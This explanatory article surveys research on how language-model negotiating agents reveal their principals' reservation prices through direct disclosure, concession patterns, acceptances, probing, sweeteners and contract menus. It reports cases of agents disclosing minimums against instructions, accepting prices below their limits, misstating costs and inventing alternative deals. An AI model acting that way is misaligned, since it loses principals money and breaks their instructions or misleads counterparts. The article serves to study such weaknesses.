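# How language-model negotiating agents can be led to reveal their reservation prices

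## Private limits in bargaining and how they can be found out

In one of the simplest kinds of negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange offers for a single item until one accepts or walks away. Each side usually has a private limit, the worst price it would accept rather than have no deal. Economists call this limit a reservation price, and a seller's is commonly called a floor. Each side would like to know the other's limit because it shows how much further the price can move.

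In the last few years, researchers and companies have started using language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to negotiate. A person or firm, called the principal, gives the model a limit and some instructions, and the model does the bargaining. An opponent can then try to get the model to reveal the limit, for instance by making small concessions and watching the replies, or by adding cheap extras to an offer and seeing what changes.

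A party's limit mostly comes from what it would have if the talks failed. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024), a paper on software that bargains, defines the limit that way and treats it as private information. Someone who can sell a laptop to a shop for $600 today has no reason to take $580 from a stranger, and the stranger generally doesn't know about the shop.

### A laptop with a $600 floor

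Suppose an agent is selling a laptop. It asks for $1,000, but its principal has told it not to accept less than $600. A buyer is willing to pay up to $900, and neither side knows the other's limit.

Any price between $600 and $900 leaves both sides at least as well off as no deal. This range is the zone of possible agreement, and its width, $300, is the surplus, or the total gain from a deal. The price determines only how the two sides divide it. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, write the division as shares. If the seller's limit is s, the buyer's limit is b and they agree on a price p, the seller's share is (p − s)/(b − s) and the buyer's is (b − p)/(b − s). The shares add up to one, so inside the zone every dollar one side gains comes from the other.

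The $1,000 asking price is an anchor, an opening offer that pulls later offers and the final price towards it. Individual rationality is the requirement that an agent never accept terms worse than its own limit, so an agent that sells the laptop for $590 has broken it. The requirement is weak, since an agent that sells for $601 every time still meets it.

If neither side has a special advantage, the natural guess is a price at the midpoint, $750, where each side gains $150. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in game theory for dividing a surplus between two parties in equal positions, gives the same answer. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, illustrate it with a kilogram of rice that the seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00 and the buyer could get elsewhere for $2.00, which gives a price of $1.50. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at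 the Bargaining Table*, call the midpoint the fair price. They had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google model, bargain without knowing each other's limits, and the final prices missed the midpoint by an average of about 8.7% of the surplus, which would be about $26 on the laptop.

If the buyer learns that the agent's floor is $600, the buyer can offer $610 and refuse to move. The agent must then choose between $10 above its floor and no deal, so an agent that only compares the offer with its limit accepts. The buyer's gain rises from $150 to $290, and the principal receives $140 less.

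In theory, a party who alone knows the other's limit should take most of the surplus, by making take-it-or-leave-it offers or by strategic delay. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the opposite when they had five models bargain over cheap groceries. Buyers who knew both limits got only 32% to 37% of the surplus against sellers who knew only their own limit and a range for the buyer's. The informed models tended to concede towards their uninformed opponents' high anchors.

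*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result, and the difference seems to depend on who makes the final offer. In its shortest game, one side names a price and the other can only accept or reject it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing both roles and the buyer naming the price, sellers got 27.4% of the surplus in completed deals when the two sides knew only that a profitable price existed. When both sides knew both limits, sellers got 0.4%. In the laptop example, those shares correspond to prices of $682 and $601. When the game was extended to six messages, sellers got 32.6% even though both sides knew both limits. So a buyer that knows the seller's floor can get a price near $600 if it can also end the bargaining, but it may gain much less from that knowledge if it keeps haggling.

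### The agent that holds the number

A language-model agent here is a model plus a prompt, which is text the model receives before the bargaining starts. The prompt contains the principal's limit and instructions. The model then writes both the messages and the offers.

Deng and colleagues' prompt is a good plain example. It tells the seller's model, "Your minimum acceptable price is", followed by the figure, and adds that the model must never offer or accept less. On each turn the model first writes its strategy in parentheses and then its message. The surrounding program deletes the parentheses and forwards the rest. (In early versions the models sometimes treated the minimum as a target to aim for, so the researchers added several sentences insisting that the minimum was absolute.)

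Bergemann and colleagues separate talk from commitment more strictly. Their agents use separate commands to make offers, respond to offers and send messages, and only offers and acceptances are binding. This makes each side's concessions easy to measure, but it doesn't make the limit any safer. The limit is still in the text the model uses to write its next message to the opponent, and the safeguard against revealing it is mostly an instruction. The buyer's prompt in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating models, tells the model never to reveal the reservation price in the message field, because the counterpart can read it. The same prompt tells the model to infer the counterpart's hidden characteristics from its price moves and language. Designers who expect their own agent to make such inferences should probably expect the opposing agent to make them too.

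A buyer's agent needs to know the most its user will pay, or it can't tell when to accept, when to counter and when to leave. Erdogan and colleagues describe a user who hopes to pay $500 for a product but would pay $1,000 if necessary. A seller who learned of the $1,000 limit would know how much more to demand.

### Three ways a limit gets out

An agent can reveal its principal's reservation price by simply stating it. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, illustrate this with a used-car sale. The principal, who is the seller, is asking $15,000 but would accept $12,000. She has told the agent not to reveal her minimum or that she is motivated to sell. When the buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, the agent replies that she would go as low as $12,000. Li and Shi also count related failures in which no number appears in the live chat. The agent may remark that the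 seller seems pretty motivated, or it may say nothing in the chat and then include the minimum in a draft listing.

One participant's agent also disclosed its budget in an experiment with real goods, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude models bought and sold the belongings of the company's staff. The agent began its search for a bicycle by announcing that it had up to $100 to spend, and it ended up paying $65. Anthropic had given every participant a $100 budget, so the sellers may not have learned much from the announcement.

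A sequence of offers can also point to the limit, with no slip of the tongue at all. In one of Deng and colleagues' sample conversations the seller's floor is $1,000 and its asking prices run $2,000, $1,500, $1,200, $1,100. The cuts get smaller, from $500 to $300 to $100. The seller's private note beside the last one reads: "Make a smaller concession to show that I am approaching my limit". Bergemann and colleagues go further and recommend this in the prompt, which advises tapered concessions as a signal of the limit. The signal is useful to a seller who wants the buyer to stop pushing, and for the same reason it is useful to the buyer. If the laptop agent's prices go $1,000, $850, $750, $690, $655, a buyer who simply continues the pattern will end up close to $600. (An agent could taper towards a false limit instead, and then the buyer's estimate would be wrong.)

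More generally, offers carry this information because a party's fallback changes what it makes sense to propose. Florijn and colleagues give an example in which Bo can make one dinner proposal to a friend. Sushi is worth 0.9 to Bo, and the friend would agree to it with probability 0.2. Fast food is worth 0.3, and the friend would agree with probability 0.9. If a refusal leaves Bo with nothing, fast food is the better proposal, with an expected value of 0.27 against 0.18. If Bo has a meal in the freezer worth 0.2, sushi is better, at 0.34 against 0.29. So if Bo proposes sushi, a friend who knows Bo's tastes has evidence that Bo has a meal to fall back on.

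Finally, the agent's acceptances and refusals bracket its limit. If the laptop agent obeys its instructions and accepts $620, its floor is $620 or less. If it refuses $550, its floor may be above $550, but the refusal doesn't prove it, because a seller can refuse an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one. Deng and colleagues' seller with the $1,000 floor turned down $1,050, noting privately that the offer was acceptable but that a higher price seemed possible. In another run, a seller with the same floor refused $1,000 and then $1,050, and the buyer left.

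Erdogan and colleagues print a conversation in which a seller's refusal misleads the buyer. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 tells a GPT-5.1 buyer that 25 is below its cost, although the seller has just calculated, in reasoning the buyer cannot see, that 25 would give it a profit of 2.6. The buyer then concludes in its own reasoning that the cost is probably somewhat above 25. It raises its offer to 26, close to its limit of 26.6, but the seller refuses again, so they miss a deal that would have profited both. Erdogan and colleagues don't claim that this single transcript shows an intention to deceive, but it does show that a buyer who takes refusals at face value can misjudge the seller's floor.

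Acceptances are firmer evidence of an agent's limit, but they are reliable only if the agent respects that limit, and agents sometimes don't. Across 180 negotiations with incomplete information about the other side, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price 13 times, and only a safeguard in the program stopped it. An acceptance also normally ends the bargaining, so what it reveals is useful only if the same parties deal with each other again.

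Keeping a limit secret and holding to it are separate skills. In Li and Shi's car sale, the buyer goes on to offer $11,500 in cash today, take it or leave it, and the agent accepts, although its minimum was $12,000. A buyer could have won that concession without knowing the minimum. An agent could also reveal its minimum to a buyer who then fails to use it, as many of the models in the grocery experiment might.

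### Concession probing and sweeteners

Concession probing means making small, successive concessions to infer the other side's limit from its replies. A concession is any change in one side's offer that favours the other side. Say the laptop buyer offers $400, then $450, $470 and $480, and the agent answers with the four lower prices listed above. The buyer has moved by $80 and the agent by $345. The buyer has also collected four replies, each with a price and some wording to interpret, and hasn't yet offered a price that the agent could accept. Probing takes time, and the buyer risks the agent ending the conversation.

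A sweetener is an extra of little or no value to the recipient, added to an offer to win acceptance or to learn from the reaction. The word is a descriptive label, not a standard technical term. Suppose the agent has refused $650, and the buyer repeats the offer but promises to collect the laptop this evening. If early collection is worth about $5 to the principal and the agent now accepts, then its floor can't have been much above $655, and the earlier refusal was a bargaining stance. This inference is less reliable with a language model than with a careful human seller, since the model may simply be responding to a friendly gesture. In Bergemann and colleagues' set-up, the command for making an offer has a "side_offer" field for such extras next to the price, and the prompt encourages agents to explore bonuses and bundles. However, their measures of gain count only the price, so the results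 can't show what effect an extra had. No known experiment isolates either tactic against language-model agents, so most claims about their effect are inferred from experiments on something else.

Neither tactic is improper in itself. Florijn and colleagues note that people often describe negotiation as making concessions towards an outcome both sides can agree on. Two parties with private limits have few other ways of discovering whether such an outcome exists. Bergemann and colleagues interpret the seller's side of this as price discrimination, with successive offers serving to find out what each buyer is willing to pay. In ordinary commerce a buyer may open as low as he likes, raise his offer gradually and keep his top price to himself, and the law doesn't treat that as cheating. An observer also couldn't easily tell a probe from a normal offer, since they differ only in what the buyer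 means to learn.

When an agent negotiates, the person who bears the loss isn't in the room. A woman selling her own laptop can notice that a buyer is raising the offer by $10 at a time and stop answering. Her agent has only its instructions, and Li and Shi argue that the habits of a helpful assistant work against those instructions, because developers have built assistants to help whoever is talking to them, which here is the opponent. If the laptop sells for $610, she sees a completed sale above her minimum price and can't tell that she could have got $750.

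Project Deal gives some reason to take this seriously, although it didn't test probing. The agents closed deals without asking their principals for approval, which Anthropic says it wouldn't recommend outside an experiment. In the mixed markets, participants represented by the weaker of two Claude models got worse prices on average. They later rated the fairness of their individual deals at an average of 4.06, against 4.05 for deals by the stronger model, on a scale where 4 is even-handed. Anthropic also says that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf don't exist yet, so it is unclear what a principal could do about a bad deal even if she noticed it.

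## A house sale: reading a limit from successive offers

Small concessions work as probes only if the other side responds with concessions of its own, as people usually do. *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange* describes negotiators as normally matching each other's concessions, which shrink as the two sides get closer to a deal. Each response gives the buyer another price, and after a few, the buyer can try to estimate the price they are approaching.

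The laptop sale shows how that calculation works. The evidence from language models, which comes mainly from a simulated house sale, is weaker than it first appears.

### Sellers that imitate the buyer

Computer scientists wrote rules for this kind of bargaining long before language models were used for it. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) sets out formulas that a program can use to choose its next offer. One group of formulas imitates the opponent. If the buyer raises their offer by £2, the program lowers its price by £2, or by the same percentage as the buyer's last move. Faratin and colleagues suggest imitation for an agent under little pressure to agree, because it protects the agent from exploitation.

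Imitation doesn't protect the limit, though. Suppose the laptop agent imitates percentages and opens at $1,000 against a buyer's $300. The buyer raises its offer by 10% at a time, and the agent divides its price by the same factor, to $909, $826, $751, $683 and $621. The next price would be $564, but the formula never goes below the $600 floor, so the agent asks for $600, and does so again after one more raise. The buyer has now seen the floor, and its own offers have only reached $585.

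A buyer would first need to know that the agent is imitating. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, point out that this is easy to guess by making a few random offers at the start and looking at the responses. A buyer who does this is already probing, but for the opponent's method instead of its limit.

A language model isn't programmed with such a formula. It may well do something similar, because it has learned from a great deal of text in which people trade concessions, but that is an inference.

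### Two calculations on the laptop

Suppose the agent's prices are $1,000, $800, $700 and $650. The cuts are $200, $100 and $50, each half the size of the one before. If the pattern continues, the remaining cuts of $25, $12.50 and so on add up to $50, so the price approaches $600 but never passes it. More generally, if each cut is a fraction r of the one before, the estimated limit is the last price minus the product of the last cut and r/(1 − r).

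The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the offers. If the last price had been $660, the last two cuts would have been $100 and $40, r would have been 0.4, and the estimate would have been $633. A $10 difference in one price therefore moves the estimate by $33. The calculation also gives only the price the offers are approaching, and the buyer has to assume that this is the seller's floor.

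The other calculation uses the clock. Faratin and colleagues also give formulas that make the price depend on how much time is left. In the simplest version, a seller's price is

price = ask − (ask − floor) × t^(1/β)

where t is the share of the available time that has passed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. At the deadline the price equals the floor. The number β sets the pace. With β below 1 the seller holds out and makes most of its concessions late, which Faratin and colleagues call a Boulware tactic. With β above 1 it gives way early, and they call it a conceder. For a laptop with an ask of $1,000 and a floor of $600, the prices are:

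| Tactic | t = 0.1 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware (β = 0.5) | $996 | $984 | $900 | $676 | $600 |
| Equal pace (β = 1) | $960 | $920 | $800 | $640 | $600 |
| Conceder (β = 2) | $874 | $821 | $717 | $621 | $600 |

(The labels are easy to get backwards. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, the paper with the house sale, print the same kind of formula and attach "conceder" to values below 1. But a value of 0.5 makes the exponent 2, and t² stays small until late, so that seller is the one holding out.)

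The Boulware seller's price has dropped by $4 at t = 0.1 and by $16 at t = 0.2. Doubling the time multiplied the drop by four, so the exponent must be 2. At t = 0.1, t² is 0.01, so the $4 drop is one hundredth of the distance from ask to floor. That distance is therefore $400, which puts the floor at $600. A buyer who knows the rule can work this out with four fifths of the time left, even though the seller has held firm and lowered its price by less than 2%.

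The estimate depends heavily on that last condition. If the agent rounded its prices to the nearest $5, the buyer would see $995 and $985, and the same calculation would put the floor at about $808. If the buyer thought the negotiation was half as long as it really is, the estimate would be $900. Yu, Ren and Zhang note that negotiators are unwilling to reveal their deadlines, strategies and reserve prices, and that this makes them hard to learn about. An agent can also mix rules. Faratin and colleagues let a program take a weighted average of a clock-based price and an imitative one, so part of each cut responds to the buyer rather than to the time.

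Still, some methods for language-model agents use simple price schedules. OG-Narrator, for example, raises a buyer's offer in a straight line from 50% of its budget to 100% over the course of the conversation. A seller that recognised the method could find the buyer's limit by doubling the opening offer, so $450 for the laptop would mean a limit of $900. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested OG-Narrator and criticised it for a different reason, that the schedule was too rigid to adapt to the seller. Five buyer models using it against a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller closed an average of only 42.6% of their single-product negotiations.

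### Estimates that allow for doubt

Both calculations produce a single number without showing how reliable it is. Bayesian estimation assigns probabilities to several possible limits and updates them as offers come in. Zeng and Sycara (1998), in *Bayesian Learning in Negotiation*, modeled learning this way in a negotiation model called Bazaar. They found that learning was beneficial in their theoretical analysis and first experiments.

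The laptop buyer might start out thinking that the seller's floor is $500, $600 or $700, each equally likely. The selling agent has just cut its price by $50, to $650. A seller that respects its limit wouldn't ask for $650 if its floor were $700, so the buyer rules out $700. The buyer also estimates that a seller with a floor of $600 would make such a small cut 60% of the time at this stage, and a seller with a floor of $500 only 20% of the time. The odds are now three to one, or 75% for $600 and 25% for $500.

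The buyer can use this without being certain. Suppose it can make one final offer and would pay up to $900. An offer of $610 succeeds under either floor and gains $290. An offer of $510 would gain $390 but succeeds only a quarter of the time, for an average gain of $97.50, so the buyer offers $610.

The 60% and 20% figures are the weak point. To estimate them, the buyer needs to know how sellers with different floors behave, which is mostly guesswork when the seller is human. With a language model, the buyer could in principle do better by running the same model a few hundred times with various floors and counting how often it responds in each way. That assumes the buyer knows which model it faces and roughly what the prompt contains.

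The same reasoning works on an agent that bargains as well as possible. In Florijn and colleagues' dinner example, sushi becomes Bo's better proposal once the fallback meal is worth more than about 0.13, so a friend who knew the other numbers and saw Bo propose sushi could infer that the fallback was worth more than that.

Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues surveyed many such methods in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, sorted them by learning technique and gave guidelines for measuring how well each kind works. But negotiations are often short, which leaves these methods little to learn from. In the house sale, talks between language models averaged about five or six turns.

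### How people respond to shrinking concessions

In experiments with people, shrinking concessions hurt the side that received them, although the laptop arithmetic suggests they should hurt the seller by revealing the seller's floor. *The impact of concession patterns on negotiations* (Tey, Schaerer and colleagues, 2021) reports seven studies with 2,311 participants. People who received a series of shrinking concessions took the pattern as a sign that the other side was close to its limit, and they made less ambitious counteroffers. In one study they also reached worse deals.

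INSEAD Knowledge's *Negotiators Should Decrease Concessions Across Rounds* describes one study in which MBA students negotiated the rent of a flat advertised at $1,500 with a bot landlord called Casey. For some students, Casey lowered the rent by $100 three times. For others, it went to $1,300, then $1,225, then $1,200. Both groups therefore saw the same last price, and only the steps leading to it differed. Students who had seen equal steps then offered $811 on average, while those who had seen shrinking steps offered $879.

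In another study, buyers bargained with a bot over a second-hand laptop priced at $1,500. Their final offers averaged $909 after equal concessions, $975 after concessions that shrank at a moderate rate, and $937 after one huge concession followed by tiny ones. The researchers think people have to notice the pattern, but that too steep a drop makes the original price look like a fluke.

An older experiment is consistent with this. *Level-of-Aspiration Theory and Initial Stance in Bargaining* reports that bargainers made larger initial concessions to an opponent whose early concessions got smaller than to one whose concessions stayed constant or grew.

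These results are compatible with the arithmetic, because the effect of a signal depends on what the buyer believed beforehand. If prices approach $600, a laptop buyer who assumed that the agent's floor was $750 learns that the price could fall another $150, while one who assumed $450 learns that this estimate was too hopeful. In Tey and colleagues' studies, the pattern led people to estimate a higher limit for the other side than other patterns did, so they asked for less. People who had set their own target before the talks were able to protect themselves.

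Few people make shrinking concessions unprompted. When the researchers asked 150 experienced professionals to plan four rounds of offers as a seller, 40% chose equal steps and 6% chose shrinking ones. Language-model sellers may make shrinking concessions more often, since some prompts, including Bergemann and colleagues', recommend them. But Tey and colleagues studied how people respond to these concessions, and we can only guess whether a language model acting as the buyer would react as the MBA students did.

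### The house sale

Shah and colleagues borrowed their scenario from an earlier study of human negotiators. A house is listed at $240,000, and the buyer and seller have the same description and the same recent prices of comparable houses. The seller's private limit is $225,000 and the buyer's is $235,000, so the midpoint between the limits is $230,000. Four OpenAI models each played both sides in 100 negotiations, and the researchers studied both free-text and numbers-only talks. All four are small models from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. The paper's claim that better models don't negotiate better rests on a comparison among these four.

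| Negotiator | Median price, free text | Median price, numbers only | Seller's share of the surplus, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | $228,000 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0% |

The sellers did badly. With two of the models, the median price was the seller's floor, so the typical seller gained nothing from the deal. This might suggest that the buyers had worked out the floor, especially as Shah and colleagues report that all four models anchored at exactly $225,000 as buyers.

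But the researchers may have given them the figure. The buyer prompts printed in the paper, which come from later variants of the experiment, start with a "target price" of $225,000, and a buyer that opens at its target hasn't inferred anything. It is also unclear whether these anchors are opening offers, because Shah and colleagues define the anchor in one place as the initial offer and in another as the central value of a curve fitted to all the offers. The anchors they give for people, $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers, can hardly be opening offers, since a buyer wouldn't normally open above the seller's price.

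The sellers' disclosures are more direct evidence of a leak, because the buyer doesn't have to infer the limit from a series of offers. In the free-text talks, sellers using GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini often disclosed their reservation prices early, which Shah and colleagues describe as a violation of instructions. They also report early disclosure by GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini in the numbers-only talks, presumably because those sellers offered their reservation price. However, Shah and colleagues don't give a count, and the seller prompts in the paper contain no instruction to keep the minimum secret, so the experiment doesn't establish how often a model breaks such an instruction.

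### What the fitted curves can tell

To describe how each side conceded, Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to its offers:

offer = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn number, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The curve flattens out at d − b and d + b, and a controls how quickly it moves between them. They chose this curve because a negotiator may hold firm at first, give way in the middle and hold firm again at the end, a pattern that the power of t in Faratin and colleagues' formula can't reproduce. They also suggest that the two flat ends match the negotiators' reservation prices. If so, fitting the curve would be another way to estimate a seller's floor. But the curve has four unknown numbers, and five or six turns aren't enough to estimate them very well. They don't compare the fitted ends with the true limits.

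From the curve they calculate a concession-rigidity index, 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of turns and 1.32/|a| is the length of the stretch in which concessions are fastest. A negotiator who makes all its concessions in a short burst scores near 1, and one who concedes steadily scores near 0. With a equal to 1 and five turns, for example, the index is 0.74. (The constant is doubtful, because the condition the paper states for the ends of that stretch gives about 1.76. The paper also defines the index elsewhere as the share of turns in which an agent refuses to concede, which is a different quantity.)

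In free text, people scored 0.64 as buyers and 0.72 as sellers. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, which Shah and colleagues take as a sign of over-compliance. But its median anchor and median deal were both $225,000, so the typical buyer seems to have got its price while hardly changing its offer. A nearly flat series of offers can also produce a low score, so the index doesn't distinguish a buyer that concedes steadily from one that hardly moves.

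Shah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the strategy in each turn, and people checked a sample of the labels. Active listening and empathetic probing made up 30% of the human strategies and less than 5% of any model's. Anchoring followed by gradual concession made up 50% of GPT-4.1 nano's strategies, 34% of GPT-4o mini's and 18% of people's. So some of these models often conceded gradually, but the labels don't show whether they learned anything from the replies.

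Shah and colleagues also varied the bargaining positions by giving each side better or worse alternatives and more or less time pressure. In free text with the house details included, GPT-4.1 nano's median price was $235,000 in five of the six variants, and GPT-4o mini's was $225,000 in all six. The price depended much more on which model was negotiating than on which side had the stronger position, and offers that don't change with a seller's situation can't reveal much about it.

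The larger difficulty is that the limits never changed. The prompts for strong and weak sellers both set the minimum at $225,000. To show that offers reveal a seller's minimum, an experimenter has to vary that minimum and see whether the offers change with it.

### False patterns and reversed offers

Even when offers follow a clear pattern, the agent may have chosen that pattern to mislead. A laptop agent with a floor of $600 could ask for $1,000, $900, $850 and $825. Because the cuts halve each time, the buyer would infer a floor of $800. Casey, the bot landlord, used much the same tactic on the MBA students, and the researchers note that shrinking concessions signal a limit whether or not it is real. Staging a false limit is also a possible defence, though it has drawbacks. An agent can also mislead with words. In the house sale, o4-mini invented an alternative deal 7% of the time, compared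 with 3% for people.

Offers can also stop following a pattern by accident. Oh and colleagues built AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets for testing language-model negotiators. In one conversation they print, a GPT-4o mini buyer lowers its offer from $480 to $475 and then $450, and later returns to $480 before the two sides agree. People's offers generally move in one direction, towards a settlement. Oh and colleagues say the behaviour is especially common in smaller models, but this is one example and they don't give a rate.

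A seller who tried to extend that series would get a meaningless estimate. It could still conclude that a buyer that has offered $480 and respects its limit can pay at least $480, whatever it says afterwards. Likewise, a seller's minimum is no higher than the lowest price it has asked. These bounds are more reliable than extrapolation when agents are erratic or stage their offers, but they narrow the range less.

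No known experiment tests concession probing directly on language-model agents. One could do so by giving the same seller model many different floors and having it negotiate with two kinds of buyer. One would raise its offer in small steps, and the other would reach the same offer in a single jump. If small steps reveal the floor, the first buyer should estimate it more closely and be able to use that estimate to negotiate a lower price.

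## A menu of contract terms: what low-value extras reveal

A buyer who doesn't want to raise the price can change something else in the offer. For the laptop, that might be the collection day, the form of payment or a spare mouse offered along with the cash.

Offering an extra can keep the talks going. Suppose the laptop agent has called $650 its last price and the buyer is at $590. Repeating $590 gives the agent little to respond to, and a higher offer would cost the buyer money. Offering to collect the laptop this evening gives the agent a reason to write again, and each message is another chance for it to cut its price or reveal something about its limit. Because such talks are often short, one more reply gives the buyer noticeably more to observe.

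Offering an extra can also prompt a concession, since people tend to match concessions and an extra looks like one. If the agent responds to the offer of early collection by cutting its price to $635, the buyer has saved $15 and may have given up nothing.

The buyer can also learn private information from the agent's reaction. If the agent is keen on collection this evening, its principal may need the money soon, and a seller in a hurry often has a poor fallback. The buyer would learn much less from keenness on the mouse. The most informative extras are probably those whose value depends on the same circumstances as the reservation price.

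### Honest trades

A sweetener differs from an honest trade across issues, in which each side gives up what it values less. In *Negotiating Deals*, a review of negotiation research, De Dreu (2014) notes that agreements over several issues can create value by benefiting the two sides in different ways.

In *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson give an example with three apples and three oranges. A man values every piece of fruit at $5. A woman values each apple at $10 and doesn't want the oranges. If they split the apples and the oranges evenly, each gets $15 worth. If he takes the oranges and one apple and she takes the other two apples, each gets $20 worth.

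Early collection of the laptop could be such a trade. If it saves the seller a trip worth $20 and costs the buyer nothing, they can take $10 off the price and both gain. To find this trade, they have to reveal what they care about, but the seller doesn't have to reveal the lowest price it would accept.

### What an accepted extra proves

Suppose a buyer who doesn't know the floor offers $590 in cash, and the agent refuses. The buyer adds an item worth $5 to the seller, and the agent accepts. This places the floor between $590 and $595 only if the agent valued the item correctly. If it treated the item as worth $15, its floor could be as high as $605. With the $600 floor used so far, accepting would be a mistake, because the principal would receive only $595 in value.

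Offering the agent $595 in cash in a new conversation with the same starting prompt distinguishes between the two explanations. If the agent accepts, its floor is probably no higher than $595. If it refuses, it seems to have overvalued the item. The conversation has to be new because an agent that has already haggled for a while might accept $595 just to finish.

An experimenter would need to repeat each offer many times, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and a refusal can be a bluff. Suppose that in 100 runs of each offer, the agent accepted $590 in 10 runs, $595 in 15, and $590 plus a $5 item in 70. Adding $5 in cash would have gained 5 acceptances, while adding the item would have gained 60, so the item's value couldn't explain its effect.

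A private buyer can't do this with a laptop that is sold once. If a shop uses the same agent for every customer, buyers can start a new negotiation each time, provided the agent keeps no record of earlier ones.

The puzzle also depends on the item having a definite value to the agent. If the prompt only forbids selling below $600, the agent has to guess whether its principal would accept $590 and a $15 mouse.

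If the agent values the item correctly, offering the item narrows the range no better than offering $5 in cash would. The buyer still benefits because the item may cost them less than $5 and their cash offer stays at $590.

### When the same package sells better

People sometimes respond to how a seller presents an extra as well as to its value. *Is that all?*, a dissertation, examines the "that's-not-all" technique, in which the seller improves an offer before the customer can answer. The student blog *Behaviour Change* (2015) describes one of the experiments on it that the psychologist Jerry Burger published in 1986. When the seller presented two cookies as an addition to the original offer, 73% of people bought, compared with 40% when the seller described the whole package at the start. Changing Minds' *not all*, a web page on persuasion, reports a similar effect for a price cut. Of the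 customers who heard a price of $1 and then an immediate reduction to 75 cents, 73% bought, compared with 44% of those who heard 75 cents from the start.

The cookie experiment shows why the $590 inference is risky. Both groups could buy the same package, but their acceptance rates differed widely. Someone who attributed the difference to the cookies' value would overestimate how much customers wanted them.

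Psychologists disagree about the cause. One explanation is reciprocity, where the customer feels a need to return a favour. Another is that the customer anchors on the first offer. Burger's fifth experiment supported anchoring, according to the abstract reproduced in the blog post *BUT WAIT… THERE'S MORE!*. *When And Why Does The Thats-Not-All Compliance Technique Work?* described the earlier results as mixed, and its own later experiment supported reciprocity but not anchoring.

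No known experiment has tried the technique on a bargaining language model. The laptop case also differs from Burger's because the agent has already refused $590 before the extra is offered.

The closest evidence comes from shopping agents. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) summarises an experiment called ABxLab, which varied prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive texts and found large, predictable shifts in what several models chose. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) found that promotional cues also strongly influenced agents that operate web pages. For example, agents told that their user valued frugality tended to stop searching once they found a product with an advertised discount. Overvaluing a low-value contract term would be a similar mistake, but these agents were choosing from listings, with no opponent trying to find their reservation price.

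### Gold, silver and bronze

A buyer can also offer the seller a choice of two packages, so that the choice reveals some of the seller's private information. Economists call this screening. The laptop buyer might offer $700 today or $740 in a month. A seller that takes the $700 gives up $40 to be paid a month sooner, so it probably needs the money. The buyer can use this knowledge to lower its offer to $660, but only if the original offer wasn't binding.

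In *The Negotiation Trap*, Engel (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate what a firm could earn from such a menu. The prompt describes a maker of custom video screens with no serious competitor. Each screen costs €20,000 to make. Raw materials occasionally run short, and production is 20% cheaper if the firm can schedule it freely. Under the uniform contract, the firm bears both risks. Under the menu, a "gold" contract guarantees delivery on a fixed date, "silver" lets the firm move the date, and "bronze" lets it cancel.

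In each condition, Engel asked GPT-4o 100 times what the firm should charge, and separately how many screens it would sell. For the uniform contract, the average price was €25,319, and Engel assumed 100 sales. The table is derived from the regression results in the paper's appendix. Each price is an average, with the expected number of sales in brackets.

| How the firm offers the menu | Bronze | Silver | Gold | Profit compared with uniform contract |
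|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices set before the customer chooses | €22,160 (30) | €25,649 (51) | €28,680 (36) | +29% |
| Prices set after the choice | €22,910 (29) | €26,368 (49) | €29,218 (39) | +39% |
| After the choice, silver and gold labelled "upgrades" | €24,085 (50) | €26,930 (37) | €29,727 (24) | +32% |
| After the choice, silver and bronze labelled "savings" | €21,225 (18) | €24,071 (35) | €27,300 (63) | +16% |

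Engel attributes the extra profit to price discrimination, or charging customers according to what they are willing to pay, and names two sources for it. Customers differ in how much they would pay for the protective term. Their choice of term may also signal how much they would pay for the screen.

The prices don't show the second source very clearly. If choosing bronze marked a customer as unwilling to pay much, a firm that waited for the choice should charge that customer less. GPT-4o raised all three prices when the firm waited, and it raised bronze the most, by about €750. Part of the profit probably has nothing to do with price discrimination either. GPT-4o expected the menus to bring in 11 to 17 more sales, and customers who accept a flexible date make production cheaper. (The size of the gain is also uncertain because the reported baseline profit, €815,297, implies a cost of about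 €17,200 per screen instead of the €20,000 in the prompt.)

In the "upgrade" version, the website had already ticked bronze, and in the "savings" version it had ticked gold. GPT-4o predicted that the ticked option would sell best in both. Profit was 14% higher with "upgrades" than with "savings", mainly because the firm sold so few bronze contracts in the "savings" version and charged less for them. But the upgrade label did no better than the same menu without labels.

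Engel also compared the menu with personal data of the kind websites collect. When the firm set its prices after the customer chose, the menu raised profit about as much as knowing that the customer lived in a wealthy San Francisco neighbourhood. Combining the menu with any of ten such facts raised profit further. In a follow-up, GPT-4o ranked five contract terms by how much a customer's choice would reveal about willingness to pay. It ranked protection against cancellation and a guaranteed delivery date highest, and a promise not to use purchase data in future negotiations lowest.

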